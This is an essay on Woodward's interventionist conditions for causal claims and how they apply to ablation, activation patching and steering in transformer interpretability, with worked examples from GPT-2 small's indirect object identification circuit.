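# Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, applied to edits of neural network activations

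## Woodward's four conditions and the parts of a transformer

In the philosophy of science, the interventionist theory of causation is the view that one variable causes another if a suitably clean manipulation of the first would change the second. James Woodward gave the theory its standard form in *Making Things Happen* (2003), whose central definition sets out four conditions a manipulation must meet to count as clean enough. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, routinely perform manipulations of broadly this sort. They overwrite or shift the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text, and they measure how the output changes. They then conclude that the numbers, or some concept the numbers carry, caused the output. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how well the edit meets Woodward's conditions and on which variable the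 conclusion is about, since an edit may be a perfect intervention on a list of numbers but a poor one on the concept that the researcher takes the list to represent.

### Barometers and placebos

The theory starts from the idea that if C causes E, then someone who could change C in the right way could change E. Woodward observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that statisticians and experimental scientists find this connection illuminating, while philosophers have mostly been suspicious of it. Much of the difficulty is in the phrase "in the right way", and two examples show why it needs to be spelled out.

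A barometer reading predicts storms without causing them. Atmospheric pressure (Z) both moves the needle (X) and brings on the storm (Y). Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days, that the barometer is always accurate, and that storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Storms then occur on 31% of all days (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), but on 80% of days when the needle points to "low". If an experimenter instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to set the needle to "low" or "high", storms will follow on about 31% of days with either setting. The association disappears, as it should, because moving the needle does not affect the weather.

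Suppose instead that the experimenter looks up the pressure first and sets the needle to match. Her hand still moves the needle in place of the air. But storms follow on 80% of the days when she chooses "low" and on 10% of the days when she chooses "high", so someone reading the results naively would conclude that the needle is a cause of storms. Woodward uses this case against an earlier version of the theory, in which Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) tied causation to what a free agent could bring about. Even if the experimenter chooses freely, her experiment fails because her choices correlate with the pressure.

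The placebo example has a different fault. An experimenter gives some patients a drug that has no effect on their disease, but knowing that they are being treated helps them recover, so they do better than patients who don't take the drug. Assigning the drug by coin toss would not remove this difference, because giving the drug affects recovery through the patients' knowledge and not through the drug itself. Here too, it would be wrong to conclude that ingesting the drug causes recovery.

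Woodward describes manipulation in causal terms, without reference to a human agent. He treats an intervention as an idealised experimental manipulation, an exogenous causal process (one that comes from outside the system under study) that changes the variable of interest (Woodward 2000). A person or a randomising device can carry out an intervention, but a causal claim can be true even if no intervention takes place. The theory is a version of a counterfactual theory, so it concerns what would happen to the effect if an intervention on the cause were to occur (Woodward 2007).

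### The definition of an intervention variable

The definition involves three variables. The target variable, X, is the candidate cause, and the outcome, Y, is the effect the experimenter measures. The intervention variable, I, is whatever sets the value of X in the experiment. In the barometer example, I is where the experimenter chooses to push the needle, X is the needle's position, and Y is whether a storm occurs.

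In plain words, I has to make a real difference to X, and while it does so it has to take X over completely from whatever normally controls it. It must have no influence on the outcome except by way of X. And it must not go together with anything else that influences the outcome independently of X. The philosophers Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, reproduce the exact text from page 98 of Woodward's book, which comes to the following:

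- I1, the fixing condition: I causes X.
- I2, the switch condition: I has certain values at which X no longer depends on its other causes, and its value depends on I alone.
- I3, the no-other-route condition: every directed path from I to Y passes through X. (A directed path is a chain of causal arrows that all point the same way.)
- I4, the independence condition: I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts along a directed path avoiding X.

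An intervention is then the event of I taking a value that causes X to take some definite value. I2 mentions "certain values" because I works like a switch. When the switch is off, X is governed by its usual causes. In its other positions, I disconnects those causes and governs X alone.

The experimenter who matches the needle to the pressure satisfies the first three conditions. Her hand moves the needle, the pressure no longer moves it, and her hand cannot affect the weather. She violates I4 because her choice of position correlates with the pressure, which causes storms without going through the needle. The experimenter with the useless drug violates I3 because a directed path runs from giving the drug to the patient's expectations and then to recovery.

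Read literally, I4 also fails in the placebo case, because expectation causes recovery by a route outside the drug and correlates with treatment. In general, when I acts on the outcome through some further variable, I will normally correlate with that variable, so an intervention that violates I3 tends to violate I4 too. The two conditions are still worth separating because the correlation has a different source in each case and needs a different remedy. In the barometer case, the correlation comes from how the experimenter chose her settings, and choosing them by coin toss removes it. In the drug trial, the manipulation itself produces the correlation, and the only way to remove it is to block the extra route, for instance by giving the comparison group a dummy pill so that both groups have the same expectations.

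A well-run randomised trial is therefore the standard example of an experiment that meets the conditions. Baumgartner and Drouet take the coin that assigns patients to treatment or control as I, treatment as X and recovery as Y. The coin determines who receives the drug, does not directly cause anyone to recover, and is independent of the patients' other characteristics. The second of these is safe to assume only if the patients do not know which group they are in. An example about wine and heart disease from Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* shows what I2 contributes. People of different socio-economic status drink different amounts of wine, and status may also affect the heart by other means. If random assignment determines whether participants drink or abstain, status no longer influences their drinking. The experimenter does not need to know whether status influenced drinking before the experiment,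 because the assignment would break any such connection.

Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y, so a claim that a manipulation is clean is incomplete unless it names the outcome. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, writes intervention as a three-place relation between I, X and Y. In another example from his paper with Drouet, researchers give an antidepressant to find out whether depression causes insomnia. If the drug also makes people sleepy in its own right, I3 fails and the test is worthless. But the same drug, given to the same patients, might be a good intervention on depression with respect to some other outcome that sleepiness does not affect.

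The choice of X can also cause problems. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses a clinical trial that sets patients' total cholesterol by diet and then compares their rates of heart disease. Total cholesterol has two major components, one that protects the heart and one that harms it, and many mixtures of the two add up to the same total. So the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease has no definite size until someone specifies the mixture, even if the trial is free of confounding and random error. The total might work quite well for a different health outcome. This problem with the choice of variable arises before anyone can usefully ask whether the trial meets I1 to I4.

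### The later version, and Pearl's alternative

Woodward restated the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, labeling the conditions M1 to M4. The two lists express the same idea but do not match line by line.

| 2003 | Later version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| I1 and I2 | M1: I is the only cause of X, so that I alone sets X's value | One condition replaces two |
| I3 | M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route that leaves out X | Very little; Woodward gives the placebo as the case to exclude |
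| I4 | M3: no cause of I also affects Y by a route that leaves out X | A claim about causes replaces a claim about statistics |
| No separate condition | M4: the other causes of Y keep their values, unless they lie on the path from I through X to Y | The holding fixed of other causes becomes explicit |

The change from I4 to M3 affects which experiments qualify as interventions. Dong notes that I4 is equivalent to saying that I and Y share no common causes if one accepts the common cause principle, which holds that when two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a cause. But correlations can also arise from how an experimenter selects cases. If she discards every trial in which the setting of I and some other cause of Y disagree, the two will correlate in the remaining trials even though nothing caused both. I4 excludes such an experiment, while M3, read literally,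 does not. The 2003 wording is therefore the better guide to experiments on networks, where the researcher chooses the cases.

M4 overlaps with I3. If giving a drug raises expectations and expectations aid recovery, the manipulation violates M4 because it changes another cause of Y, and it violates I3 because it has a second route to Y. M4 also directly requires every other cause of Y to keep its value, except those on the causal path from X to Y, which must be free to change if X is to have any effect. On a natural reading, this covers cases that a search for causal paths might miss, in which changing X changes another cause of Y because X and that cause are related by definition. The 2003 conditions assume that no such relations hold among a model's variables, as Dong notes in a footnote, and they need amending where such relations do hold.

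The computer scientist Judea Pearl works with a different notion of intervention, and it is the one that most people in machine learning have in mind. He represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable:

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of Xᵢ within the model, and Uᵢ stands for the influences the model omits. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, which one could in principle disrupt without affecting the others. To intervene on Xᵢ, we replace its equation with Xᵢ = xᵢ and leave every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this replacement with the do-operator, so P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability distribution of Y after the replacement. It may differ greatly from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases in which X happens to equal x. In the barometer example, which uses invented figures, the probability of a storm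 given that the needle points to "low" is 0.8. Given do(needle = "low"), it is 0.31, the same as the overall probability of a storm when nobody touches the barometer.

Pearl's operation makes no reference to an outcome. One specifies X and a value, and the rest of the system is intact by stipulation. Woodward raises two objections to this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mechanisms that stay intact include the one, if there is one, that connects X to Y, so it is hard to see how one could use this notion of intervention to explain what it is for X to cause Y without going round in a circle. Moreover, Pearl's "causal effect" is the whole distribution of Y after the replacement, which mixes the contribution of X with that of everything else. If Y = aX + U, then do(X = x) gives ax + U, and the part due to X alone does not stand out. Woodward prefers to define the effect as a difference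 between two interventions in the same background circumstances B:

effect = Y under do(X = x) in B − Y under do(X = x′) in B

In the linear case this equals a(x − x′), because U cancels. Interpretability researchers follow Woodward here, usually without saying so, whenever they report how much an edit changed the output relative to the unedited run.

The example of the moon and the tides gives another reason to want conditions on I as well as a rule for plugging in values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward credits Chris Hitchcock with observing that the equation linking the moon's gravity to the tides can be written in either direction. The algebra allows someone to set the tides to a new value and calculate what the moon's pull would have to be. But no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull, and Woodward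 thinks this asymmetry is in a sense built into M1 to M4.

Even an ideal intervention on X may leave Y unchanged when X does affect Y. Woodward gives the equations Y = aX + cZ and Z = bX, in which X affects Y both directly and through Z. Substitution gives Y = (a + bc)X, so if a = −bc the two effects cancel and no intervention on X alone will change Y. X is then not what Woodward calls a total cause of Y. It is still a direct cause, because Y would respond to an intervention on X if further interventions held Z fixed. A null result from a single edit therefore shows that there is no total effect, but leaves open whether there is a direct one.

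Discussions of network edits often use three terms from this literature. A hard (or "surgical") intervention cuts X off from its usual causes. A soft intervention adds a new influence on X and leaves the usual causes working. A fat-handed intervention changes X and also directly changes another cause of Y. Eberhardt notes that, because of I2, the 2003 definition allows only hard interventions. Opinions differ on how much this restriction matters. Baumgartner and Drouet regard I2 as the least significant of the four conditions, arguing that soft interventions also support a good deal of causal inference.

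Baumgartner and Drouet also raise a more serious objection. Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation. He denies that this is viciously circular, because deciding whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y requires knowing how I relates to X and to other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet reply that trying to justify the belief that a given I is an intervention leads to an infinite regress. One has to know that I causes X, which on Woodward's definition requires a possible intervention on I. That requires a second intervention variable, which must itself be a cause of I, and so on. They conclude that in practice the justification must come from another kind of causal knowledge, such as the background knowledge that coin tosses do not cure diseases.

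### A transformer as a system of equations

Researchers have an unusual amount of that other kind of knowledge for claims about a network's internal numbers, because a network is a program and they can read it to see which quantities are used to compute which others. The network described below is a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models.

A transformer receives a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has served as a test object in much interpretability research, has 50,257 of them. The network first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), and combines it with information about the token's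 position in the text. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running vector, one for each token position, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. If r is the residual stream at some position when it reaches a layer, then the layer computes

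r′ = r + a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₂
r″ = r′ + m

where a₁ to a₁₂ are the outputs of the twelve attention heads at that position, m is the output of the MLP, and r″ passes on to the next layer. Because each component adds its output and overwrites nothing, whatever an early layer has put into the stream remains there for later layers to use, unless some later component adds a vector that cancels it. This also means that information can travel from an early layer to the output without passing through any particular head in between.

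An attention head moves information from one position to another. At position i, the head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, and the weights for a given i sum to one. They depend on how well a vector derived from the stream at i (the "query") matches a vector derived from the stream at j (the "key"). The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values", and maps the result back into the space of the residual stream:

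aᵢ = W_O (A_i1 W_V x₁ + … + A_ii W_V xᵢ)

W_V and W_O are matrices set during training, and x_j is the residual stream at position j after normalisation. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at the last position might give most of its weight to "Tower" and copy information from that position about which tower it is.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix to return to the original size. Researchers call the intermediate entries neurons.

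LayerNorm is the normalisation that precedes each of these components. It subtracts from the vector the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift learned in training:

x = γ · (r − mean(r)) / sd(r) + β

Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, though many recent models use a variant that omits the subtraction. The division makes every normalised entry depend on the whole vector. If an edit makes one part of the residual stream much larger, the standard deviation grows, and later components receive a smaller version of everything else.

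After the last layer, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into the output probabilities at that position, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The outcome Y in an interpretability experiment is most often the probability of a particular token or the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

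These steps form a functional causal model in Pearl's sense. The variables are the activations, meaning all the numbers and vectors that the network computes while processing an input. The equations are the program's operations, with the learned weights as constants, and the prompt comes from outside. There is no error term U, because the same prompt and weights produce the same probabilities, apart from rounding. Chance enters only if someone then draws a token from those probabilities. Hitchcock's doubt about which way the arrows run does not apply here, because the program computes one activation before another.

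The barometer's common-cause problem also arises throughout a transformer. The prompt causes practically every activation as well as the output, so an activation may predict the answer perfectly even if no later component uses it. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier to read "France" or "Italy" off the residual stream in the middle of the network, and it is right every time. This result is equally compatible with the vector causing the network to answer "Paris" and with the vector only reflecting the prompt, as a barometer reflects air pressure. To find out which is true, she has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

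A transformer's code has variables for activations but none for concepts such as "country" or "truthfulness". When X is a concept, the researcher needs a theory of how it relates to the activations. The code doesn't specify that relation, so the regress that Baumgartner and Drouet describe applies again.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To edit an activation, a researcher inserts a few lines of code that pause the computation at a chosen point, change a value, and let the computation continue. Woodward's intervention variable I is this edit, including the choice of value to write. When I is off, the network runs normally. Because the network is deterministic, I4 requires statistical independence across a collection of runs, and whether this holds depends on how the researcher pairs prompts with edits.

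Let h be the activation under study, such as the residual stream at one position or the output of one head or neuron. In a normal run, h = f(parents), where the parents are the earlier activations the network uses to compute h. Each kind of edit replaces this equation with a different one.

Ablation replaces the activation with a value meant to remove the component's contribution:

h ← c

The constant c may be zero or the average of h over a large set of prompts. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" drops sharply when researchers ablate a head, they usually conclude that the head contributed to the answer.

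Patching, for which the longer name is interchange intervention, replaces the activation with the value that it takes on another input:

h(base) ← h(source)

The base prompt is the one whose run is edited, and the source prompt supplies the new value. Suppose the base is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the source is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the source prompt, saves h, and inserts the saved value at the corresponding point of the base run. If the network now answers "Rome", h presumably carried something that distinguishes the two prompts and that later components use. The network produces the inserted value on ordinary text, unlike most constants that one might choose for an ablation.

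Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation in order to push the output in a chosen direction:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Researchers commonly compute v by averaging the activation over prompts that express some quality, such as politeness, and subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. Ablation and patching replace the old equation for h with the written value, exactly as Pearl's do-operator does. Steering keeps the old equation as a term in the new one, h = f(parents) + αv, so the intervention is soft because the prompt still influences h after the edit.

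## Overwriting one activation vector

An edit that overwrites one vector with a value chosen in advance meets all four of Woodward's conditions. For example, X could be the output of a single attention head in GPT-2 small at the last position of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and Y could be the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher picks 768 numbers before the run, and during the run her code replaces the head's output with them.

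### Checking the conditions against the code

The network's program provides the causal knowledge needed to check Woodward's conditions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a network's computation graph as "by definition" the full causal graph from its input to its output probabilities.

I1 requires the edit to cause X. The code assigns the new value, c, to the variable that holds the head's output, so X equals c, and a different c would have produced a different X. The edit could fail to meet I1 only through a programming error, such as writing to a copy of the vector that no later step reads. The researcher can rule out such an error by printing the value that the next step receives.

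I2 requires X to stop depending on its usual causes. The head may still compute its attention weights and its weighted average, but the assignment replaces the result with c. If someone changed "Eiffel" to another word, X would stay at c, although the change would still reach the output through the rest of the network.

I3 requires every route from the edit to Y to pass through X. In the layer equation r′ = r + a₁ + … + a₁₂, the edit changes one of the twelve head outputs. The other eleven heads read r, which the edit doesn't change, so their outputs stay the same. Most components in later layers will take new values, but only because they read a stream that now contains c. Through LayerNorm, a large c also shrinks what later components receive from the other heads. This shrinking is an effect of X, because the network computes the normalisation from r′, which the edit affects only through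 X.

I4 is a condition on the whole set of runs. The researcher can run every prompt both with and without the edit, so whether the edit is on is independent of the prompt. A drug trial can't do this, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated at the same time. She could still violate I4 by choosing the vector based on the prompt, as the experimenter did by setting the barometer needle to match the pressure. If she wrote one vector on prompts about Paris and another on prompts about Rome, and then compared the two groups of runs, the logits would differ because the prompts differ, even if no later component used the head.

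### A network with four variables

A network small enough to solve by hand shows the same thing. Its input is u, and it computes

a = 2u
b = u
y = a + b

Without the edit, the model returns y = 3u. The edit replaces the first equation with a = 10 and keeps the other two, so y = 10 + u. After the edit, a no longer depends on u, but b still does.

| u | y, unedited | y, with a set to 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
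| 1 | 3 | 11 | +8 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | 21 | 17 | −4 |
| 9 | 27 | 19 | −8 |

In unedited runs, y rises by 1.5 whenever a rises by 1, because b rises along with a. Intervening on a gives the correct figure for its effect on y. Setting a to 10 and then to 4, with u unchanged, changes y by 6, or 1 per unit of a.

Suppose the researcher always sets a to 4u in the same network. I4 then fails, but the other conditions hold because the edit fixes a, overrides the equation a = 2u, and reaches y only through a. Since y is now 5u, it rises by 1.25 per unit of a across her edited runs. Comparing each edited run with the unedited run on the same input gives the correct ratio of 1, because y and a both change by 2u.

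Interpretability researchers call the change in output from the unedited run an indirect effect, because it is the part of the input's influence that passes through the edited component. Mueller and colleagues trace this measure to Pearl and to the statisticians Robins and Greenland. To calculate it for a change of input from 1 to 3, we keep u at 1 and set a to 6, the value it would have at u = 3. This raises y from 3 to 7, so the indirect effect through a is 4. Changing the input itself would raise y by 6, and the remaining 2 passes through b.

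### Conditions that hold by construction

Even if every overwriting of a vector meets the conditions automatically, the result of the edit is still informative, because the construction guarantees a clean test without determining its outcome. If the last equation of the small network were y = b, the same edit would meet the same four conditions and y would not change. Similarly, a coin toss secures I4 in a drug trial by design, and the trial is still informative. Anyone could work out the result for GPT-2 small from its weights, but there are over a hundred million of them, so in practice this means running the edited network.

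The objection does have some force against the weaker finding that a head's output causes the answer. That finding is close to trivial, because under Woodward's theory X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Almost every vector in a transformer feeds into the output by some path, so some replacement value will almost always shift the logits a little. (One exception is what the last layer writes at an earlier position, which has no path to the prediction at the final position.) The experiment is informative because it shows how far the logits move and in which direction, and how this compares with the same edit on other heads.

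### What the result supports

If the edit lowers the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 2, this shows only that replacing this head's output with c, at this position and on this prompt, has that effect. Researchers often want to claim more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what ablation and patching can support, and one of its examples is an attention head known as 9.6. The network reads two sentences in which Mary gives things to John, and has to supply the final name. Suppose researchers replace the head's output with its value from a prompt with the names swapped, and the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary". This shows that intervening on the head changes this behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not show that head 9.6 is the mechanism for the task, since other paths may exist, or that the result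 will hold for every prompt of the same form.

The table above shows that an edit's effect can depend on the inputs even when the equations stay the same. The edit raises y at u = 1 and lowers it at u = 9. The average change in y is +4 over the inputs 1, 3 and 5, but −4 over 5, 7 and 9. Researchers who average over prompts therefore need to say which prompts they used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines the reported figure as an average over a specified population of intervention tests.

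Joshi and colleagues are more cautious than they need to be about what a single run can establish. They use Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose rungs are association, interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case, and they place ordinary patching no higher than the second rung. On their account, saying what the network would have answered on this very prompt if an activation had been different requires a structural model, because one must first infer the hidden factors behind the observed run and hold them fixed. That is a real obstacle in medicine, where a patient's hidden traits affect recovery, but a deterministic network has no such hidden factors, and the program is the structural model. In the small network with u = 1, one edited run establishes that y would have been 11 if a had been 10. (If the outcome is a randomly drawn token, the researcher also has to reuse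 the same random numbers.) Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers. It seems to always do so for claims about vectors, though their caution is justified when the counterfactual is about a concept.

### When X is a concept or a function

In the small network, halving a always gives u, so a researcher might call a "the network's record of u". Setting a to 10 should then make the network return 15, as it does when u = 5. With u = 1, it returns 11 instead, because b still carries the true value of u. The edit is a perfect intervention on the number a, but it fails I2 as an intervention on the network's record of u, because part of that record, b, still depends on the input.

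The reverse problem arises when one vector encodes several properties. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that single neurons often encode more than one property, and that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. The head's output in the Eiffel Tower prompt might encode both the city and the country. If X is the city, overwriting the whole vector also changes the country, which may favour "Paris" independently of the city. I3 then fails, although it holds for the same edit when X is the whole vector.

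Overwriting a also cannot show how a normally depends on u. I2 requires the intervention to cut a off from its usual causes, so setting a to 10 gives y = 10 + u whether the network computed a as 2u, u² or u + 7. The claim that a head copies city names is about how the head's output depends on its input, so testing it requires varying that input and observing the output.

Work on the board game Othello shows that a vector's label can be wrong even when edits to the vector succeed. Millière and Buckner recount how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of moves without giving it the rules or board layout. The researchers could decode the state of the board using probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly. This is much better evidence for a concept than a drop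 in performance would be, because the hypothesis about the board predicted how the output would change. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that the network records each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Their finding changed only the description of what the activations stood for, since the earlier edits had changed the activations exactly as intended.

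Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard this combination of perfect access and poor understanding as peculiar to the field. Researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision, like a physicist who could see every subatomic particle and move each atom at will. Yet understanding "remains elusive", they write, because the variables that would explain the network's behaviour are generally features, which researchers have to posit, rather than neurons or parameters. Woodward's conditions are easy to meet for variables that researchers can set directly, but the explanations they want are mostly about features.

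### Interventionism in interpretability research

Millière and Buckner make the most explicit use of Woodward. They adopt his notion of a direct cause, which requires holding all other variables fixed. Plain overwriting leaves later components free to respond, so it measures the total effect instead. They also describe iterative nullspace projection as "directly inspired" by accounts like Woodward's. In this technique, the researcher trains a linear probe to read some property, such as grammatical number, from the network's vectors. She removes the direction that the probe relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. If the network then performs worse, she infers that it was using the property. Millière and Buckner liken the removal to an intervention that breaks the property's links to the system and leaves its other mechanisms intact. The code guarantees that the other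 mechanisms stay intact when a whole vector is overwritten, but not when a direction is removed, because grammatical number may share that direction with something else the network uses.

Mueller and colleagues base their survey of interpretability research on David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation and Pearl's mediation analysis. They compare possible units of study, and the comparison applies to the gap between vectors and concepts. Layers and neurons are natural parts of the model, so they are faithful to its computation by definition, but they are often hard to interpret. Directions that researchers find by training a separate tool are easier to interpret but may not be faithful to the model. Mueller and colleagues also warn that finding influential components is not enough to understand a model. For example, a model might refuse a request because of a concept of toxicity or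 merely because the request mentions a demographic group, and an edit that stops the refusal could be consistent with either cause. Causal abstraction, which maps a network's variables onto those of a simpler model, tries to state what would decide such questions.

Some writers claim much more for these edits. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching delivers "definitive causal claims" and "rigorous causal proof", and concludes from a restored answer that the patched component is responsible for the reasoning task. The first phrase is fair if the claim is about a vector, but showing that a component is responsible for a reasoning task requires much more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three assumptions behind patching studies that researchers often leave unstated: that the chosen components account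 for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest. A claim about what c does to a logit difference needs none of these. If the patch activates a dormant circuit, for example, that circuit's contribution is part of the effect of X. But a claim about how the unedited network performs a task depends on all three.

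Joshi and colleagues raise a related worry, that patching and steering change both a variable and how the rest of the network processes it. If this means that later components receive unusual inputs and may behave unusually, it is a good reason not to infer normal function from an edited run. But it is not an objection to treating the edit as an intervention on the vector, because the later components still apply the same equations with the same weights.

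Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers' wording goes beyond their methods, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, first annotated the claims, and seven models then repeated the classification with only moderate agreement. Of the 185 claims that received a valid score, 53.5% used language that could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supports, typically by reporting a patching result with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% if one excuses wording that may be just convention. The study treated hedged claims as unhedged, and Joshi and colleagues caution that the figures describe the field's vocabulary, not the reliability of its findings.

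## Ablating an attention head and choosing the value

To find out what an attention head contributes, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with another vector. The choice of vector can change the size and even the sign of the measured effect. In the best-known example, from *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object, while "John" is the subject.

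The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit of the indirect object, which is the correct answer, minus the logit of the subject. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

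### The circuit and how mean ablation tested it

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for most of the network's performance on a task. A person could solve the indirect object identification task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out roughly the same procedure.

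At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce the same signal using previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads read the signal and direct the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The three name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and eight backup name movers do the copying if the regular ones are missing.

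Wang and colleagues found most of these heads by working backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a similar sentence with different names, but let the change reach only certain later components. The heads whose replacement most lowered the logit difference became candidates for the circuit.

They used mean ablation to test the result and to look for heads they had missed. They first tried setting heads to zero, but the results were noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. So they replaced each head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only the part of the output that varies across the set.

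The reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", because an average over the original kind of prompt would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every such prompt. They also averaged within each template, because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The resulting vector still gives later components the information that a name belongs at its position, but not which name.

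To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, treating a head at one token position as separate from the same head at another, and left the MLPs alone. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it. Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness. A high score doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because the model may have a second mechanism outside the circuit. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the two. The results were close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets that made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's entire logit difference.

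### Three values and three counterfactuals

I1, the fixing condition, requires the edit to set X but doesn't specify a value. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt, all satisfy it. A head's output has no "absent" setting, although the word "ablation" suggests removal. The layer adds some vector to the residual stream in every case, and the zero vector is one option among many.

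An effect is a difference between two settings of X, so each kind of ablation measures a different effect. Suppose a network computes y = |a − 4|, where a is 3 on half of inputs and 5 on the rest. On the current input, a is 5, so y is 1.

| Value written to a | y after the edit | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | +3 |
| The mean, 4 | 0 | −1 |
| A resampled value, 3 or 5 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are all correct values of y for different settings of a, and they lie on the same V-shaped curve. They contradict each other if someone reads them as measurements of how much a contributes to y. By Woodward's definition a is a cause of y, since setting it to zero changes y, but the resampling result shows that the differences in a that actually occur do not affect y. Mean ablation has its own effect in this example because a never equals its mean, 4, on any input. Mean ablation usually keeps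 a network closer to its normal activity than zero ablation does, but the mean of an activation's usual values may itself be unusual.

The size of the disagreement depends on the shape of the relation between X and Y. Write a head's output on some prompt as μ + δ, where μ is its average and δ is how far it departs from the average on this prompt. If Y rises by k for every unit of X, then

effect of zero ablation = −k(μ + δ)
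effect of mean ablation = −kδ
effect of resample ablation, averaged over draws = −kδ

In the linear case, mean and resample ablation agree on average, and zero ablation differs from them by −kμ, the effect of removing the constant part. Any difference between mean ablation and the average over resampled values must come from nonlinearity, such as the bend in |a − 4|. Transformers have many nonlinearities, including LayerNorm and the activation functions in the MLPs.

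*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in models trained to reason, uses the same division into μ and δ to explain why it chose zero ablation. In pilot experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. But zero ablation removes both parts, so the paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". This caution is appropriate, since the drop might be due entirely to removing the constant part, μ.

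Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, agree that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and they recommend taking the replacement from a second prompt. The choice of that prompt determines what the experiment tests. For "The Colosseum is in", a replacement from "The Louvre is in" helps trace how the model handles the landmark, while one from an Italian translation helps trace where it stores the language. Neither experiment would detect a component that responds the same way to the two prompts being compared.

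### How far the scores move

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) is a clear early demonstration that these choices matter. It lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, and compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

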